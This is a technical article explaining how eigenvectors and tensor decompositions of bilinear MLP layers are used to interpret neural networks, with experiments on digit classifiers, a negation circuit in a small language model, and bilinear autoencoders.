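When the inputs are 0 or 1, this product is a logical AND. If only one input is 1, the two eigenvector terms are equal and opposite, so the output is 0. If both are 1, they add along the first eigenvector and cancel along the second, so the output is 1. The product doesn't act as an AND for negative inputs, since (−1, −1) also gives 1. Pearce and colleagues found a pair of eigenvalues of this kind, 0.62 and −0.66, in a small language model. They are the two outliers for an output that needs both a negation and a sentiment word.

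An eigenvector without such a partner can compute exclusive or (XOR). If the only nonzero eigenvalue is 2, with eigenvector (1, −1)/√2, the output is (x₁ − x₂)², which is 1 at (1, 0) and (0, 1) but 0 at (0, 0) and (1, 1). An eigenvector's term is large when the input matches only its positive or only its negative entries, and small when the input matches both. Someone who examines the top eigenvector but ignores a partner of nearly equal size could therefore mistake an AND for something else.

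A single hidden unit has at most two nonzero eigenvalues, whatever its rows l and r:

½(l·r + ‖l‖‖r‖) and ½(l·r − ‖l‖‖r‖)

The first eigenvalue is never negative and the second is never positive. If l and r are at right angles, the eigenvalues have equal size and opposite signs, as for x₁x₂. If l and r point in the same direction, the second eigenvalue is zero and the unit computes a square.

### What an eigenvector leaves open

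The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary. If Qv = λv, then Q(−v) = λ(−v), and since (−vᵀx)² = (vᵀx)², either choice gives the same output. Researchers often plot eigenvectors of image models as pictures, with positive entries in blue and negative ones in red, so the choice of sign only decides which parts are blue and which are red. In their early paper, Pearce and colleagues chose the sign that made the blue part look like the images with the strongest activation. The sign of the eigenvalue does matter, because a positive eigenvalue can only raise the output and a negative one can only lower it.

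A bilinear layer without biases also gives the same output for x and −x, so one eigenvector can respond to two opposite patterns. In the same paper, an eigenvector for the digit 1 had positive and negative parts that matched 1s with different slants.

Equal eigenvalues determine the eigenvectors even less. For x₁² + x₂², Q is the identity matrix and every direction is an eigenvector. When eigenvalues are nearly equal, a small change in the matrix can rotate the eigenvectors a lot. A matrix with rows (1.01, 0) and (0, 1) has its eigenvectors along the axes, while one with rows (1, 0.01) and (0.01, 1) has them at 45 degrees, although no entry differs by more than 0.01. The plane spanned by the eigenvectors of two nearly equal eigenvalues is therefore more meaningful than either eigenvector.

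### Bounds and truncation

Because the eigenvectors have length 1 and lie at right angles, the squares (vᵢᵀx)² add up to ‖x‖², the squared length of the input. The output is therefore ‖x‖² times a weighted average of the eigenvalues, and an average cannot fall outside the range of the numbers that go into it:

λₘᵢₙ‖x‖² ≤ xᵀQx ≤ λₘₐₓ‖x‖²

For inputs of length 5, x₁x₂ lies between −12.5 and 12.5. The input (3, 4) gives 12, and the maximum occurs at about (3.54, 3.54), along the first eigenvector. Many transformers rescale each vector to a fixed length before the MLP, so a bound like this can hold for every input the layer receives.

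The bound also applies to whatever a researcher leaves out. Order the eigenvalues by size, ignoring sign, and keep only the first k terms of the sum to get a matrix Qₖ. The discarded terms form a quadratic of their own, whose largest eigenvalue in size is λₖ₊₁, so

|xᵀQx − xᵀQₖx| ≤ |λₖ₊₁| ‖x‖²

For example, if the eigenvalues are 3, −1 and 0.1, dropping the third changes the output by at most 0.1 for any input of length 1.

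No other matrix of rank k, meaning one with at most k nonzero eigenvalues, has a smaller worst-case error. The top k + 1 eigenvectors of Q span k + 1 dimensions, so any matrix M of rank k sends some unit vector w in that span to zero. Then (Q − M)w = Qw, which has length at least |λₖ₊₁|. For a symmetric matrix, the largest stretch of any unit vector equals the largest absolute output on any unit vector, so the worst-case error of M is at least |λₖ₊₁|. The truncation also minimises the sum of squared differences between its entries and those of Q.

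Pearce and colleagues suggest that once researchers have explained part of a layer, they could prove how much the unexplained weights can add to its output, which could support safety guarantees. The paper does not carry out such a proof.

"Best" refers to all inputs of a given length, but real inputs may lie mostly in a few directions. Ranking eigenvectors by eigenvalue can therefore differ from ranking them by their actual effect. An eigenvalue of 3 contributes only 0.03 if inputs typically have a component of 0.1 along its eigenvector, while an eigenvalue of 0.1 contributes 0.9 if that component is typically 3. The two rankings mostly agreed in the early experiments on handwritten digits, where the eigenvector with the highest average activation often had the largest or second-largest positive eigenvalue.

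### Starting with or without known features

Finding eigenvectors requires choosing an output direction, which takes some prior knowledge. Pearce and colleagues describe three procedures suited to different amounts of prior knowledge.

A researcher who already has features for both the inputs and the outputs can rewrite the weight tensor in terms of them, with the change-of-basis formula, and skip the eigenvectors. The features need not be at right angles. Suppose the input features are (1, 0) and (1, 1), present in amounts z₁ and z₂, so that x = (z₁ + z₂, z₂). Then

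x₁x₂ = z₁z₂ + z₂²

The two features interact with each other, and the second also interacts with itself.

When the features come from sparse autoencoders, Pearce and colleagues describe the input with decoder directions, which an autoencoder adds up to rebuild an activation. They describe the output with encoder directions, which measure how active each feature is. Their dictionaries for a small language model contain 2,048 features, so each output feature has about 2.1 million possible interactions between input features. But only 30 input features are active at any one token, which leaves 465 interactions. The algebra is exact for the input as the autoencoder rebuilds it, but these interactions omit the products that involve whatever the autoencoder misses.

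A researcher who knows only the output features can calculate an interaction matrix for each and find its eigenvectors. This works best when only a few outputs matter, such as the ten classes of a digit classifier. Eigenvectors for the same output are orthogonal, but those for different outputs overlap, so they don't combine into one short list. With 768 outputs and 768 eigenvectors each, the full list has 589,824 entries, while the layer has only 2,048 hidden units. The decomposition gives a simpler description of the layer only if most eigenvalues are small enough to ignore.

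The output directions can also come from the weights, without any features. The procedure flattens the tensor A into a matrix with one row per output and one column for each pair of inputs, then takes its singular value decomposition (SVD). An SVD writes a matrix as a sum of terms, each the product of a non-negative size σ, a unit vector over the rows and a unit vector over the columns. The vectors over the rows are perpendicular to each other, as are the vectors over the columns. Each vector over the rows is an output direction, and each vector over the columns, reshaped into a square, is an interaction matrix with its own eigenvectors. Pearce and colleagues call this a higher-order SVD, although the full version of that method also flattens the tensor along its input indices.

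A layer with two outputs shows what the procedure can recover:

output₁ = x₁x₂ + x₁²

output₂ = x₁x₂ − x₁²

The flattened rows are (1, ½, ½, 0) and (−1, ½, ½, 0). The larger SVD term has σ = √2, output direction (1, −1)/√2 and the interaction matrix of x₁². The other has σ = 1, output direction (1, 1)/√2 and a matrix proportional to that of x₁x₂. The SVD separates two computations that are mixed together in both outputs, but it ranks them by the size of their weights, which may not match their importance to the task. On a digit classifier, Pearce and colleagues found the results no easier to interpret than those for individual digits, though they expect the method to become more useful as the number of classes grows.

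Tarasov and colleagues point out that this procedure works on the full tensor, which has about 69 billion entries in a layer of width 4,096, while an interaction matrix has 17 million. A program can avoid most of that cost. The output directions are the eigenvectors of DGDᵀ, where G is a table of inner products between hidden units:

Gₕₘ = ½[(lₕ·lₘ)(rₕ·rₘ) + (lₕ·rₘ)(rₕ·lₘ)]

Tarasov and colleagues' example model has 14,336 hidden units, so G has about 206 million entries. Once the output directions are available, the rest is the ordinary eigenvector method.

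### Biases

The lifted input x̃ = (1, x) accounts for biases by adding one row and one column to Q. For example, with a single input, the unit (x + 1)(x + 2) has l = (1, 1) and r = (2, 1), and its symmetric interaction matrix has rows (2, 1.5) and (1.5, 1). The corner entry is the constant 2, the two 1.5 entries together give the linear term 3x, and the last entry is the coefficient of x². Dooms and colleagues read larger matrices in the same way. Diagonal entries multiply an input by itself, off-diagonal entries let one input gate another, and the first row and column hold interactions with the constant.

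Each eigenvector now has an extra first entry a, and its term becomes λ(a + vᵀx)², so the layer can respond differently to x and −x. The bounds still hold with 1 + ‖x‖² in place of ‖x‖², but the output may never reach them, because the extended input's first entry is fixed at 1, which can prevent it from lining up with the top eigenvector.

Without biases, a layer can only approximate linear relationships using squares and products. Pearce and colleagues left the biases out in most of their experiments, and this did no harm. The exception was a toy task in which the model had to compare a similarity score with a learned threshold. They also found that training often failed to use biases when they were available.

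The 1 in the lifted input is a convention. Replacing it with 10 and dividing the bias weights by 10 leaves the layer's function unchanged, but changes the eigenvalues for (x + 1)(x + 2) from about 3.08 and −0.08 to about 1.02 and −0.002.

### Right angles and meaningful features

The other inputs have the same problem, since eigenvectors depend on the units in which each input is measured. Here is another exact way to write x₁x₂ as a difference of two squares:

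x₁x₂ = ½(x₁/2 + x₂)² − ½(x₁/2 − x₂)²

These are the squares that the eigenvectors give after x₁ is replaced by y₁ = x₁/2. An earlier layer could output y₁ instead of x₁, and if the corresponding weights in L and R were doubled, the network would compute the same function. The directions (½, 1) and (½, −1) are not at right angles in the original coordinates, but they describe the product just as well as (1, 1) and (1, −1) do. By Sylvester's law of inertia, an invertible change of coordinates preserves the numbers of positive, negative and zero eigenvalues. The AND-like pattern of one positive and one negative eigenvalue therefore stays the same, but the eigenvectors' directions may change.

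Even with sensible units, the features a network uses need not be at right angles. Suppose an output is the sum of two squares, (f₁·x)² + (f₂·x)², with f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (0.6, 0.8). The eigenvectors are (2, 1)/√5, with eigenvalue 1.6, and (1, −2)/√5, with eigenvalue 0.4. Neither eigenvector is a feature, because the first points along f₁ + f₂ and the second along f₁ − f₂. Keeping only the eigenvector with the larger eigenvalue would blend the two features into one.

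Pearce and colleagues acknowledged in their early paper that a feature might be split among several eigenvectors, or that some eigenvectors might make sense only in combination. They also expected sparse inputs to cause trouble. If each digit in a dataset occupied only one quarter of the image, they argued, a single eigenvector would probably contain a separate pattern for each quarter. This is probably because two patterns that never occur together in training can share one eigenvector instead of using two, without changing the network's output on the training data. The square of their sum, (f₁·x + f₂·x)², differs from the sum of their squares by 2(f₁·x)(f₂·x), which is zero whenever either pattern is absent.

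*Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (2026) treats the right angles between eigenvectors as an advantage because they provide a basis for separating a layer's computations. The terms are separate in an algebraic sense, since deleting one eigenvector's term leaves the other terms of the same output unchanged. But in the example above, deleting the larger term would damage both features.

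A better decomposition of Q would not solve this, because Q lacks the necessary information. In the example, Q = f₁f₁ᵀ + f₂f₂ᵀ, and infinitely many other pairs of vectors give the same sum, including the two eigenvectors scaled by the square roots of their eigenvalues. All these pairs span the same plane, so Q determines the plane but not which pair produced it. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* reports a similar pattern in decompositions of activations, where the individual directions differed but the subspace they spanned was stable.

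A second output can make it possible to identify f₁ and f₂. If it computes (f₁·x)² − (f₂·x)², adding the two outputs gives 2(f₁·x)², whose only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue is f₁. Subtracting them isolates f₂ in the same way. In practice nobody knows in advance which combinations to take, so the decomposition has to use all outputs together.

The canonical polyadic (CP) decomposition does this by writing the tensor as a sum of R terms, each the product of one output vector and two input vectors. The vectors need not be perpendicular. Tarasov and colleagues state a condition, due to Kruskal, under which an exact decomposition is unique apart from the order and scaling of its terms. For a tensor with three indices it is

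k₁ + k₂ + k₃ ≥ 2R + 2

where each k is the largest number such that any k of the vectors for that index are linearly independent. With both outputs, the example has 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, exactly the 6 that two terms require. With one output, the sum is only 5.

In a real layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, no k can exceed 768, so Kruskal's condition can hold for at most 1,151 terms. A larger decomposition might still be unique, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The trained weights are already a CP decomposition of A with one term per hidden unit, so a new one helps only if it needs far fewer terms or has more meaningful ones. Finding the smallest number of terms that reproduces A exactly is NP-hard. For a fixed number of terms, a best approximation may not exist, because the fit can keep improving while the terms grow without limit and cancel one another.

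The Tucker decomposition is more flexible. It uses a set of vectors for each index and stores their interactions in a smaller core tensor. The flattening procedure above is a Tucker decomposition that compresses only the output index. But in a Tucker decomposition, a change to the core can undo any invertible mixing of the vectors within a set, so the individual vectors have no meaning without a further constraint, such as requiring the vectors to be orthogonal.

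The block-term decomposition, a sum of small Tucker decompositions, lies between the two. For a bilinear layer, a natural block is one output direction with a low-rank interaction matrix. The AND-like product x₁x₂ is then a single block, whereas the eigenvector method splits it into two squares. The vectors within a block can still be mixed without changing the block, and the blocks themselves are unique only under additional conditions. The researcher also has to choose the number and size of the blocks. Pearce and colleagues suggest applying sparse dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, directly to the weight tensor. This would not require the vectors to be at right angles and would favour descriptions with few active parts.

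## What the weights of trained bilinear layers contain

Every interaction matrix has eigenvectors, even if the weights are random. Only experiments can show whether a few eigenvectors dominate in a trained layer and whether a person can recognise what they respond to. Pearce and colleagues first studied small image classifiers, where an eigenvector can be drawn as a picture, and then language models with up to 335 million parameters.

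### Digits and clothes

The image models consist of a linear embedding, one bilinear layer and a linear unembedding that turns the layer's outputs into ten class scores. Pearce and colleagues trained them on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small clothing images. For each class, they used its unembedding weights as the output direction, computed the interaction matrix and mapped the matrix's eigenvectors back through the embedding to the pixels.

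Only a small fraction of each matrix's 512 eigenvalues are far from zero. For the digit 5, the top two positive eigenvectors match the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two match the bottom of the digit. The negative eigenvectors mostly match shapes that count against a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right. The Fashion-MNIST eigenvectors match edges rather than whole garments. For trousers, the top eigenvector matches the gap between the legs.

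The eigenvector terms add up to the class score, so they also show how much each eigenvector contributed to an individual decision. One badly drawn 5 received about equal positive contributions for 5, 6 and 8. The network still classified it correctly because the negative eigenvectors subtracted much less from the score for 5 than from the other two. The network also mistook a 2 for a 7. The 2 had a flat top and a steep stroke, which matched the top eigenvector for 7 better than the curvier eigenvectors for 2.

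Looking at only one eigenvector can give the wrong idea of how the network recognises a digit, though. In an earlier workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues found that the three images that most strongly activated the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. They expected the top negative eigenvector to cancel this response to 4s, because it responds to horizontal lines across the middle of the image.

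Another analysis used a singular value decomposition to choose the output directions. The most important direction separated digits with a strong vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a strong horizontal one, mainly 5. The second separated digits by the orientation of their top stroke.

### Noise and overfitting

Without regularisation, the MNIST eigenvectors have large entries near the edge of the image, where pixels are almost always blank. The likely cause is overfitting to a few unusual training images. Adding random noise to the images during training removed these entries and made the eigenvectors look more like digits. In the workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues added noise at every layer, and validation accuracy rose only from 98.05% to 98.34%, so the problem was easy to see in the weights even though it barely affected accuracy.

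Other standard remedies did not stop the overfitting. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, failed even at rates above one half. Shifting the training images by up to seven pixels only smoothed the stray patches, and it split some eigenvectors into several copies of the same pattern at different positions.

The effect of noise on the number of important eigenvectors is less clear, because the later paper is inconsistent. Its main text links more noise to a lower-rank spectrum, meaning fewer large eigenvalues. But in its appendix measurements, noise raises the number of important eigenvectors, and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowers it.

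How readable the eigenvectors are therefore depends partly on how the model was trained. The workshop model trained with both noise and weight decay was as accurate as one trained with neither, but its eigenvectors were much cleaner. Many sets of weights can solve the task equally well, and some are easier to read than others.

### Consistency and truncation

The top eigenvectors are similar across training runs, which suggests that they reflect the task rather than accidents of a particular run. Pearce and colleagues trained five models of each size and compared their top eigenvectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was between 0.8 and 0.9, and was generally higher for larger models. Two random directions in a space of 784 pixels typically have a similarity of about 0.04 in absolute value.

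Agreement between models of different sizes was weaker. In the workshop paper, the closest matches between a model of width 300 and one of width 30 had similarities of 0.5 to 0.6 for the top eigenvectors. Pearce and colleagues note that two pictures can look alike even at this level of similarity.

Pearce and colleagues also deleted all but the largest eigenvalues and measured accuracy again. Keeping 10 of the 300 eigenvectors for each digit lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. This supports ranking eigenvectors by eigenvalue, at least on MNIST, since the discarded ones hardly affected the classifications. They judged the meaning of the remaining eigenvectors by eye, and this test doesn't establish that those interpretations are correct.

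### Recovering a known rule

A firmer test is to look for a rule that the researcher already knows. In 2023 Stephen Casper trained a network to label MNIST images "True" or "False" and publicly challenged others to work out the rule. The rule was to label an image "True" if it was similar enough to one particular picture of a 1, or to the same picture with light and dark reversed. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn worked it out with a combination of methods, helped by the training data and a hint.

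Casper's network was not bilinear, so Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear one on the same rule. They computed the interaction matrix for the "True" score minus the "False" score and found one large positive eigenvalue, with the others at or near zero. The main eigenvector's positive entries match the target picture and its negative entries match the complement.

One eigenvector can cover both halves of the rule because its squared term works like an XOR and is large when an image matches either set of entries but not both. The network also needed a bias to set the threshold for "similar enough". The few remaining small eigenvectors had fitted quirks of the training data and disappeared with stronger regularisation.

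This result is better evidence than a picture that only looks like a digit, because the researchers could compare it with a correct answer. But they knew that answer in advance, and the rule was close to a single square, the easiest kind of task for this method.

### Masks built from the weights

If a classifier relies on an eigenvector, changing an image along that eigenvector should change the predicted label. Pearce and colleagues tested this by adding fixed patterns, called masks, to images. They calculated each mask from the weights, without training anything or running the network.

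Pearce and colleagues computed masks from the pseudoinverse of a matrix of the top 10 positive eigenvectors. Adding one of these masks to an image raises the image's component along one eigenvector and leaves its components along the others unchanged. Adding the eigenvector itself would be imprecise, because eigenvectors for different digits overlap. For example, if two eigenvectors are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), adding the first to an image also raises the component along the second by 0.6. Adding the mask (1, −0.75) instead raises the component along the first by 1 and changes the component along the second by 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.

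Masks for the digit 3 don't look like a 3, but they made the network label more images as 3 and lowered its accuracy far more than the same masks with their pixels shuffled. In a model trained without noise, a mask placed only on border pixels that are active in fewer than 1% of images also worked. The stray border weights were therefore a real vulnerability, which an attacker could find by inspecting the eigenvectors.

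### A model with two layers

The workshop paper also decomposed an MNIST model with two bilinear layers. It used each eigenvector of the second layer as an output direction for the first layer, which gave a separate set of first-layer eigenvectors for each direction. For most digits, the second layer had one prominent positive eigenvalue and one prominent negative one.

For the digit 6, the positive one led back to sharp strokes typical of a 6, balanced against vague shapes of other digits. The negative one led back to sharp strokes of other digits, balanced against a vague 6. Pearce and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that this helps the network reject lookalikes. A badly drawn 0 might match the vague 6 and so lower the score, while a real 6 would also match the sharp strokes and raise it by more.

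### A circuit for negation

Language models are harder to study this way, because the input to an inner layer is not a picture and it is not obvious which outputs are worth examining. Pearce and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer with 33 million parameters on TinyStories, a dataset of simple short stories, using bilinear layers in place of the usual MLPs. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the inputs and outputs of those layers to get features for both.

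One circuit has two output features that are active on words such as "not", "never" and "wasn't". The first, called not-good, makes words like "good" and "safe" more likely to come next. The second, called not-bad, does the same for words like "bad" and "sad". The two features point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.975.

The strongest interactions behind the not-good feature are between an input feature for negation and one that favours negative words. Neither kind interacts much with itself, so both must be present. For example, in a story about a naughty dog, the model might favour "bad" after "the dog was", but the circuit would shift it towards "good" after "the dog was not".

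The eigenvalues 0.62 and −0.66, already mentioned as an AND-like pair, belong to this feature's interaction matrix. To see their effect, let n be the amount of negation and s the amount of negative sentiment, and assume that the two features are at right angles and lie exactly halfway between the eigenvectors. The output is then

0.62((n + s)/√2)² − 0.66((n − s)/√2)²

| Input | n | s | First term | Second term | Output |
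|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation only | 1 | 0 | 0.31 | −0.33 | −0.02 |
| Negative sentiment only | 0 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.33 | −0.02 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1.24 | 0 | 1.24 |
| Negation with positive sentiment | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1.32 | −1.32 |

The first three rows are the AND pattern. In the last row, positive sentiment counts as the opposite of negative sentiment. This fits the real circuit, where the one positive-sentiment feature among the top interactions has the opposite sign. If the not-bad feature also reads the layer's output in nearly the opposite direction, its matrix is roughly the negative of this one, and the last row is the case that activates it.

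The combined output of these two eigenvectors has a correlation of 0.66 with the real feature's activation, or 0.76 over the inputs where the feature is active. A straight-line fit would therefore account for about 44% and 58% of the variance, respectively (the squared correlations). The remaining variance comes from the other eigenvectors and from distortion by the autoencoders.

Pearce and colleagues say that they cherry-picked this circuit, so it shows that such circuits exist in a bilinear model, but not how common they are. They also don't report removing the circuit to check that the model stops handling negation correctly. The masks provided that kind of causal test for the digit classifier, but the language results have no equivalent.

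### How many eigenvectors a feature needs

Pearce and colleagues also tested how well a few eigenvectors can predict other features. They used the TinyStories model and two larger models trained on web text, one with 12 layers and 162 million parameters and the other with 16 layers and 335 million parameters. In each model, they took a layer about two thirds of the way through and compared every output feature's activation with an estimate from its top eigenvectors, using only the inputs where the feature was active.

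The average correlation was about 0.65 with one eigenvector, and most features were above 0.75 with two. These correlations are high given that the layers have hundreds of eigenvectors per feature, so the negation circuit is unlikely to be unusual in having only a few important eigenvalues. The estimates were worse for inactive features, which Pearce and colleagues attribute to noise. A full explanation would also have to predict when a feature stays off, and it remains unclear how well a few eigenvectors do this.

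The result also depends heavily on the autoencoder. Pearce and colleagues trained five wider ones on the same layer of the largest model, each for twice as long as the one before. From the shortest run to the longest, the mean correlation with two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.59, while reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. They interpret this as a hidden transition near the end of training. A layer can therefore look much simpler with one autoencoder than with another, even when the two are almost equally good by reconstruction error, the usual measure.

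The language experiments depend on the data used to train the autoencoders, so they share a weakness of activation-based work. If a behaviour, such as a backdoor, is missing from that data, the autoencoders may have no feature to represent it. Pearce and colleagues list this dependence among the limitations of their work, and add that an eigenvector is not guaranteed to have a single meaning.

### Work by other groups

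*Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* comes close to an outside replication. Jason Abohwo and Thomas Mosen repeated the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST procedure with a different gate. Where a bilinear layer multiplies Lx by Rx, theirs first passes each entry z of Rx through

σ(z) = (z − 0.01 sgn(z))/(1 + 0.5|z|)

where sgn(z) is the sign of z. The function keeps the sign but holds back large values. For example, it turns 4 into 1.33, and it never exceeds 2.

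The top eigenvectors again looked like digits and clothes, and the first few were much more important than the others. Abohwo and Mosen also trained ordinary bilinear layers for comparison. Averaged over five runs, the cosine similarity between the two sets of eigenvectors was at least 0.95 for the most important ones and never below 0.5. The images in the original work were therefore not peculiar to one team's models. However, the new layer is not a polynomial, so its eigenvectors do not add up to its output. The similarity scores compare directions and do not measure how far the eigenvector formula is from what the network computes.

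A second group has asked whether the structure of bilinear layers makes it easier to delete one skill without damaging others. In *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, Ojasva Nema and colleagues analyse how an interaction matrix Q approaches a target matrix during training. They write both as sums of the same perpendicular components, with strength cᵢ in Q and sᵢ in the target, and derive

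dcᵢ/dt = −(aᵢ² + bᵢ²)(cᵢ − sᵢ)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ measure how strongly the two weight matrices already represent component i. Each component's strength moves towards its own target independently of the others. Setting one target to zero should therefore remove that component without changing the others.

The derivation assumes much of what it is meant to explain. It assumes that Q starts out aligned with the target's components, and that training directly minimises the squared difference between Q and the target matrix. Real training minimises errors on data, and many outputs share the same hidden units. Also, if a skill doesn't correspond to one component, removing a component won't cleanly remove the skill.

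Nema and colleagues tested networks on tasks with a known algebraic structure. In one, networks learn to add two numbers modulo 97, so that 96 + 2 gives 1. For each possible answer, the network's scores form a table with a row for every first number and a column for every second one, and a Fourier transform shows whether the table has the regular pattern that addition requires. They report that networks with multiplication recovered the structure of such tasks while ordinary ones did not, and that selected behaviour could be removed more precisely from bilinear networks than from ReLU networks. These tasks are unusually well suited to multiplication, so the results may not carry over to language, and the paper does not present bilinear layers as a general replacement for ordinary ones.

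### Quadratic features for ordinary models

All of these methods need a network built with multiplicative layers, which Belrose and Rigg call an unconventional design choice. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025) avoids this requirement by leaving the language model as it is and using a bilinear layer to study its activations.

A standard sparse autoencoder represents each feature as a single direction, but some concepts don't fit on one direction. The years of a century, for example, might lie along a curve, which the autoencoder would need many features to cover. A quadratic feature can respond to a whole region of a plane or a higher-dimensional space. Since x₁² + x₂² is constant on any circle centred at the origin, one quadratic feature can represent such a circle.

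The encoder is a bilinear layer whose input x is an activation vector from the language model. Each entry zᵢ of its output z is one feature's value and has its own interaction matrix Wᵢ. The autoencoder is trained to rebuild xxᵀ, the table of all products of two entries of x, as a weighted sum of these matrices:

X̂ = Σᵢ zᵢWᵢ

For a model of width 1,024, this table has more than a million entries, which would make training slow. Expanding the squared error avoids writing the table out:

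‖X̂ − xxᵀ‖² = zᵀGz − 2‖z‖² + ‖x‖⁴

Here G is the Gram matrix of the features, and its entries are inner products between the matrices Wᵢ. It can be calculated from D, L and R without rebuilding the table. Dooms and Gauderis trained a basic version in about 10 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

Researchers applied the method to layer 18 of Qwen3-0.6B, a standard language model from Alibaba. To find concepts that need several dimensions, they combined features that interacted strongly, used the eigenvectors of the combination to choose a three-dimensional space, and plotted activations in it. Because the projection is linear, any curve in the plot exists in the model's activations. In one plot, the first digits of years form an off-centre circle. In another, uses of the word "new" form a triangle.

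Dooms and Gauderis chose these examples from about 50 candidates. Most of the concepts they inspected were mainly linear, but roughly half showed some further structure. They also published the first four features without selection. One of these responds to words such as "world" and "global" on one side and "believe" and "think" on the other, probably because the two groups share a space without being related in meaning. Quadratic features can therefore mix meanings, as the eigenvectors of a trained layer can.

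The 2026 follow-up, *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, compares three kinds of feature on Qwen 3.5, with further tests on Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2. An atomic feature is a single square, (w·x)². A composite feature is a weighted sum of squares from a shared pool of 16,384, about 16 on average. A quadratic feature is a weighted sum that can include every square in the pool. At every layer tested, quadratic features gave the lowest reconstruction error and atomic features the highest.

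That order is expected, since each kind is a special case of the next and a more flexible model usually fits better. The number of dimensions per feature is more informative. Five dimensions capture most composite features well, but the unrestricted quadratic features spread over many more. Simple features appeared only when the autoencoder had to use few squares, so we can't conclude from the composite results that the language model itself organises concepts in a few dimensions.

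One theoretical argument in the follow-up is also weaker than it looks, because it applies the same threshold τ to w·x for a linear feature and to (w·x)² for a quadratic one. If w and x have length 1, then at τ = ½ and width 1,024 a random input activates the quadratic feature about 10⁵⁶ times less often. But the quadratic feature is active only when w·x is above 0.71 or below −0.71, while the linear feature is active whenever w·x is above 0.5. If the cutoff for w·x is 0.71 in both cases, the quadratic feature is active twice as often, because w·x can have either sign.

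Autoencoders are easier to compare with one another, because their features are polynomials whose similarity can be computed exactly from the weights. Dooms and Gauderis found that two autoencoders trained from different random starting points were over 99% similar as a whole. Matched individual features from autoencoders with different sparsity penalties had a similarity of only 0.5 to 0.6, though an autoencoder compared with itself scores only 0.65 to 0.8 on this measure. In the follow-up, individual features agreed by 15–50% across sparsity settings, while overall agreement stayed above 90% for similar settings.

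Bilinear autoencoders also reconstructed the table of products better than standard sparse autoencoders at most layers. The comparison is uneven because the standard autoencoders could use only 32 or 50 features per token, while bilinear autoencoders have no cutoff that sets small values to zero.

Only the autoencoder can be analysed exactly here. Its features are known polynomials of the activations, but the language model computes those activations with SwiGLU and standard attention, so the features can't be traced back through the model's weights in the same way. Neither paper tests whether changing a quadratic feature changes the model's behaviour in line with the feature's apparent meaning, and the follow-up describes this as the most useful next experiment.

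## Composing several layers

Pearce and colleagues analysed their two-layer digit model one layer at a time, using each eigenvector of the second layer as an output direction for the first. In a model of width 300, this can produce 90,000 first-layer eigenvectors per digit, and a third layer would raise the number to 27 million. The alternative is to treat all the layers together as one polynomial and compute with it without writing it out.

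### How the degree grows

Suppose a first layer computes y₁ = x₁² and y₂ = x₁x₂, and a second layer multiplies them. The output is

y₁y₂ = x₁³x₂

which has degree four. Since each bilinear layer can double the degree, a stack of m layers has degree up to 2ᵐ. That is 8 for three layers and 1,024 for ten.

Without biases, every term in such a stack has exactly 2ᵐ factors. Dooms and colleagues consider this harmful because real problems often depend on terms with only a few factors. They address it by including a constant 1 in the lifted input, which can take the place of unneeded factors. In a two-layer network, for example, 1 · 1 · x₁ · x₂ equals x₁x₂.

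Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, also produce terms of lower degree. Write B₁ and B₂ for the two layers, with their two inputs kept apart as before. After the first layer the network holds y = x + B₁(x, x), and after the second it holds y + B₂(y, y). Multiplied out, this is

x + B₁(x, x) + B₂(x, x) + B₂(x, B₁(x, x)) + B₂(B₁(x, x), x) + B₂(B₁(x, x), B₁(x, x))

The six terms have degrees 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4. A residual stack of m layers can therefore contain every degree from 1 to 2ᵐ, and biases add the constant term. If the constant 1 is available at every layer, a hidden unit can compute 1 · xᵢ and carry xᵢ through the layer unchanged, so a residual connection doesn't need separate treatment. A vector of 128 entries needs 128 extra hidden units for this.

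### A tree of small tensors

The price of a high degree is the number of coefficients. Take three layers, each with 128 inputs plus a constant, 256 hidden units and 128 outputs. The weight tensor has eight input indices with 129 values each, so every output has

129⁸ ≈ 8 × 10¹⁶

coefficients. Stored as four-byte numbers, they would fill about 300 petabytes. Merging the terms that differ only in the order of their factors still leaves about 2.4 trillion. Yet each layer stores only 98,816 weights, and these determine all the coefficients.

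The way out is to leave the tensor in pieces. For two layers with weight tensors A⁽¹⁾ and A⁽²⁾, the tensor of the whole network is

Tᵢⱼₖₗₘ = Σₚ Σ_q A⁽²⁾ᵢₚ_q A⁽¹⁾ₚⱼₖ A⁽¹⁾_qₗₘ

The second-layer tensor is at the top, and each of its two input indices connects to a copy of the first-layer tensor. Three layers make a tree with 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 tensors. Copies within a layer are identical, so a computer needs to store only three tensors, and storage grows in proportion to the number of layers.

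Any single entry of T is easy to compute from the tree. To find Tᵢⱼₖₗₘ, we apply the first layer to the unit vectors for inputs j and k, and again to those for l and m, then pass both results to the second layer and read output i. In the three-layer network, this takes seven layer evaluations. The coefficient of a product of eight different inputs is the sum of 8! = 40,320 such entries, one for each ordering of the inputs. If each layer's tensor is symmetric, these entries take at most 315 distinct values.

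### Why the tree can't be flattened

Cohen, Sharir and Shashua (2015) proved in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Learning* that, for a closely related kind of network, a short sum of products can almost never replace the tree. If it always could, there would be no need to deal with several layers.

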